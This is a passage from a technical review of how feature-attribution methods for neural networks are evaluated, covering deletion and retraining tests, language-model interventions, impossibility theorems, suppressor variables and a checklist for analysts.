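In *Feature Importance for Deep Neural Networks*, Fluri trained a tiny network on simulated data with 20 to 35 features. Stronger correlations between features made all the methods noticeably worse at recovering the true relationships, while adding irrelevant features had little effect. DeepLIFT recovered the relationships best in most cases, though Shapley sampling did better in the more complex ones. But DeepLIFT did poorly on *infidelity*, which measures how badly attributions predict the change in output caused by adding small noise to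 the input.

For photographs and X-rays, the closest substitute for a known formula is an outline of the relevant region. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) compared heatmaps from five methods with such outlines for 11 networks. Some networks predicted well even though almost none of the attribution fell inside the outlines. As with Czufarow and Babin's heatmap scores, a low score may mean only that the network relied on something else, such as a marking on the X-ray. The score expected by chance also varies, because the outlines covered an average of 30% of a pet photograph but only 1.4% of an X-ray of a collapsed lung.

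### Deleting and restoring features

In a deletion test, which needs no formula, the analyst replaces the highest-ranked features with baseline values, a few at a time, and records how fast the output falls. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should change quickly in both tests.

Each step of these tests computes a value of $v(S)$, the quantity that Shapley values average and that LIME and KernelSHAP fit, so methods that use the test's own masking have an advantage. In the worked function at (1, 1), deleting $x_1$ lowers the output by 2 and deleting $x_2$ lowers it by 1 if the replacement values come from (0, 0). If they come from (1, 0), deleting $x_1$ changes nothing and deleting $x_2$ lowers the output by 1, so a ranking that passes one test fails the other. An analyst can reduce this bias by running the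 test with several kinds of replacement, including ones that none of the methods use.

Deletion also creates unrealistic inputs. *Remove and retrain*, or ROAR, deals with this by deleting the top features from the whole dataset and training a new network on the rest. Katakam used it on census and credit-card data, removing up to half of the features. Averaged over the amounts removed, accuracy on the census data was 78.8% to 80.1%, depending on the attribution method, compared with 81.5% for the original network. On the credit data it was 74.9% to 76.7%, compared with 77.4%.

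Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features. The experiment doesn't establish that, because it has no random ranking for comparison and the drops in accuracy are small. For most of the methods, accuracy on the census data even rose to about 82% after the top-ranked 5% to 10% of features were removed.

Retraining also changes what the test measures. In Janzing's example, the model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, which always equals $x_1$. Deleting $x_1$ and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new model can use $x_2$, even though the original model depended entirely on $x_1$. ROAR measures which information the remaining features can't supply, so it is more useful for choosing features than for explaining a particular network.

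### Intervening inside a language model

Attribution can also divide an output among a network's internal features, which researchers can then change directly. Xie and Al-Moubayed worked with GPT-2 Small, an old language model. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites a layer's activity as a list of features (here 32,768), most of them zero for any given text.

They trained two classifiers, or *probes*, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive, and computed attributions for the probes. Then they raised 116 features one at a time inside the language model and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives the correlation of each method's scores with the size of this change and with its signed value.

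| Probe | Method | Size | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Small neural network | Gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The correlations with size are weak, and the one for gradient × input could be due to chance after correction for the number of tests. But the attributions explain the probes, while the effects come from the language model's own output. A probe may use a feature that doesn't affect the language model's next-word prediction, in which case a perfect attribution would fail the test.

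The signed column has a more basic problem, because its correlation was likely to be near zero however good SHAP is. For each feature, the researchers averaged signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences, measured against a background of 100 sentences from the same dataset. With the linear probe, this average is the feature's weight times the difference between two sample means. That difference is only sampling error, so its sign is nearly random. The probe's weights have the sign of the slope, the sign that matters when one raises a feature.

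SHAP values for single sentences don't have this problem. Among features active in the sentence, the correlation between a feature's SHAP value and the signed effect of switching it off was still only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other. These low correlations are better evidence that the attributions describe the language model poorly.

In a further test, the researchers edited sentences so they knew what had changed the sentiment. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP scored an affected feature above a random one 79% of the time. When they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence, it did so 52% of the time, which is about chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. The global SHAP ranking, which is the same for every sentence, also scored 79% on additions, so SHAP's 79% isn't evidence that it explained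 the particular sentence.

### Predicting what the network will do

Another reason to trust an attribution could be that it helps someone predict the network's outputs. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, used a student network in place of the person. They had a teacher network translate sentences into English and computed how much each source word contributed to each word of the translation. They then trained the student from scratch to reproduce the translations, with these attribution maps built into its attention mechanism, which sets how much each word draws on the others.

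The table shows how much the student's translations of new sentences overlap with the teacher's, as a BLEU score from 0 to 100. The researchers multiplied the student's attention scores by the maps, which worked best of the four ways they tried. Value zeroing erases one word's content inside the attention mechanism and measures how much another word's representation changes.

| Attribution map | German | French | Arabic |
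|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 53.4 | 59.5 |
| Teacher's attention weights | 75.4 | 82.9 | 81.6 |
| Value zeroing | 74.2 | 83.0 | 82.8 |
| Gradient × activation, encoder's last layer | 70.0 | 76.5 | 75.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 67.3 | 75.8 | 72.4 |
| Plain gradient | 66.6 | 73.4 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 66.3 | 62.9 | 72.9 |
| Gradient × input | 66.5 | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| Expected gradients | 59.7 | 58.7 | 66.7 |

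These gains are large, but they don't show that attention weights are the most faithful explanation. The researchers computed every map with the translation known, and the student also received the map at test time, so a map can leak information about the answer. A map that encoded the translation would score perfectly while explaining nothing. In a separate experiment with human translations as the target, random maps lowered the score by 2 to 3 points. This shows that not just any map helps, but it doesn't rule out a leak.

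The test also favours maps in a form that the student can use. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reconstruct each method's maps and measured how often it found the three most important source words. This success rate correlated with the translation scores at 0.88 to 0.97. Maps that resemble attention are easy for a transformer to produce and use, whether or not they describe the teacher best.

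Predicting the effects of new deletions is a fairer test, because the explanation doesn't already contain the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines attributions this way, as the coefficients of a student like ContextCite's. This favours methods that fit such a student, which is legitimate if the user cares about deletions.

A student model that passes an output test may still base its outputs on different features from its teacher. *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant* (2026) gives this warning about an image network trained to imitate a language model's grades for images of motion graphs. In that case, even the grades matched only to a limited extent on 60 new images.

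### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether a user can answer a simple question about a network from attributions, such as whether an applicant's score would rise or fall if their income rose slightly. The user sees the attributions for one input and must choose an answer. The paper's main theorem has three premises.

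1. The method is complete and *linear*. Linear here has a narrower meaning than in the Shapley axioms. If the model is a sum of single-feature curves, each feature's attribution must depend only on its own curve. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients qualify, with either a single baseline or a distribution of them.
2. The baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This is nearly always true, since a baseline is usually an all-zero input or the training data.
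3. The network could have learned almost anything outside that neighbourhood. More precisely, the set of possible models includes piecewise linear continuations of whatever the model does near the input. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Under these premises, no rule for reading the attributions beats random guessing. A one-feature example shows why. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two models:

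$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 3x & x \le 1/2 \\ 2 - x & x > 1/2. \end{cases}$$

Both $f$ and $g$ output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives the feature an attribution of 1 for each model, even though $f$ is increasing at the input and $g$ is decreasing. In general, completeness makes attributions depend on the model's output at the baseline, and a flexible model can have any output there without changing its behavior near the input.

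Suppose a rule answers "rising" correctly with probability at least $p$ for every rising model, and "falling" correctly with probability at least $q$ for every falling model. By the theorem, $p + q \le 1$, which random guessing already achieves with a coin flip ($p = q = 1/2$). This bound concerns the worst case over all possible models, so it doesn't imply that SHAP is right half the time on ordinary networks.

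Bilodeau and colleagues also prove an average-case result. For models of the form $ax^n - x$ with random $a$, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the slope at $x = 1$ at least a quarter of the time. Their proof requires the baseline to average zero, but they omit this condition from the statement of the result.

Their experiments are more relevant to practice. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether attributions could show if the output is sensitive to a feature and which direction of change in the feature raises the output. The changes covered 10% of a feature's range in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests looked at single pixels, which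 may affect the output too little for any method to detect.

The theorem does not rule out several approaches. Plain gradients are reliable for small enough changes, and every method works on a linear model. Running the network on changed inputs also works if the network's slopes have a known limit. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect, with over 90% probability, whether a ten-pixel watermark affects the output by more than 1%. For a single feature under the same limits, about a dozen random values are enough. The proof does not cover conditional Shapley values, though the researchers expect a similar result for them.

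Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline, and the theorem doesn't show that they divide it wrongly. A defender can fairly reply that they were never meant to predict small changes, but people use them for that purpose. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials in which researchers interpreted Shapley values near zero as showing that eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

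An additive student isn't complete when the network has interactions, so the theorem doesn't formally cover it. But the proof uses only models that are sums of single-feature curves. On such a model, a student with a perfect fit and uniquely determined curves assigns each feature the height of its curve minus the curve's average. This value equals the feature's marginal Shapley value, so someone who sees only this value learns no more than a SHAP user would.

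Someone who sees the whole curve can read its slope near the input, so the theorem no longer applies. This helps only if the curve's slope matches the function's slope there. For the worked function on $[-1, 1]$, it doesn't, because the curve for $x_2$ is flat while the function's slope in $x_2$ at (1, 1) is 2.

*The Attribution Impossibility* gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. If two features are nearly interchangeable and equally good models rank them in opposite orders, no single ranking that puts one above the other can be faithful to all the models. The usual solution is to report a tie. This theorem concerns rankings meant to hold across retrained models, whereas Bilodeau's applies even to one fixed network.

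### Suppressor variables

A *suppressor variable* has no statistical link to the target, but a good model uses it to remove noise from another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease linked to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model can predict the disease better by adjusting for age.

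*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives the simplest case. The target $z$ is 1 or −1, and the two features are $x_1 = z + \eta$ and $x_2 = \eta$, where $\eta$ is noise independent of $z$. The model $x_1 - x_2$ predicts $z$ perfectly, although $x_2$ alone contains no information about $z$.

Suppose $\eta$ is −2, 0 or 2 with equal probability. If $z = 1$ and $\eta = -2$, then $x_1 = -1$, $x_2 = -2$ and the model outputs 1.

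| Method | Share of $x_1$ | Share of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive student with straight-line curves | −1 | 2 |
| Marginal Shapley values | −1 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from the average input | −1 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Conditional Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three families give credit to the suppressor. Using conditional values doesn't remove this credit, because $x_2$ becomes informative once $x_1$ is known. Deletion tests would confirm the credit, since replacing $x_2$ with its average makes the model's predictions worse. Wilming and colleagues show that permuting a feature's values across the dataset has the same effect.

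Two methods, the *pattern* method and DFAX, give $x_2$ an attribution of zero. The pattern method uses the covariance between each feature and the model's output. DFAX gives zero because $x_2$ has the same distribution in both predicted classes.

Haufe and colleagues argue that a method should credit a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the target. Otherwise, they say, people can't rely on the method to check a model against expert knowledge, make scientific discoveries or choose what to change in the real world. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that many popular methods performed poorly by that standard.

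The requirement is too strict for explaining a network. If the target is "yes" whenever $x_1x_2$ is positive, as in the example where DFAX missed an interaction, both features would have to get zero. In the suppressor example, the model does depend on $x_2$, because changing that input alone changes the output. A developer debugging the model needs to know about that dependence, but an attribution to such a feature could badly mislead a doctor looking for causes of a disease, or an auditor who sees a large attribution to age and assumes that the model treats older people as more likely to be ill.

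### Checks on one's own network

No single test covers all of this, but an analyst can run a series of quick checks, starting with those that catch the crudest errors.

1. Decide what the attributions are for. Predicting small changes, dividing a difference from a baseline and finding associations in the data require different methods and different tests.
2. Run the code on a function with a known answer, such as the worked function or a small hand-built network. An error here is a bug or a misunderstanding of the settings.
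3. Replace the network's weights with random ones and recompute the attributions. For a student, this means distilling the randomised network. If the result hardly changes, it reflects the input or the method rather than anything the network learned. Passing this check shows only that the weights matter.
4. Plant a known effect in the real network without retraining it, by adding a term such as $0.5x_3$ to its output. With fresh random draws, marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients should raise the share of $x_3$ by half its distance from the baseline and leave the other shares unchanged, apart from estimation error. A student's curve for $x_3$ should gain a slope of 0.5. Adding a product of two features then shows how the method divides an interaction.
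5. Plant features in the data and retrain a copy. A column of random numbers shows how much attribution an irrelevant feature can attract. A column that changes some of the labels should receive credit, but first confirm that the copy uses it by changing that column alone. A strongly correlated column makes the test harder and more realistic.
6. Return to the original network and vary individual features over realistic values in many inputs. Include some low-ranked features, because a method that misses an important feature gives no other warning.
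7. Predict the effects of deletions that played no part in computing the attributions, using more than one kind of replacement value. Compare the errors with those of a random ranking.
8. Before drawing conclusions about the world, check whether each highly ranked feature has any association with the target by itself. If it has none, it may be a suppressor or may matter only through an interaction, and varying it together with the features it is correlated with can help to tell which.
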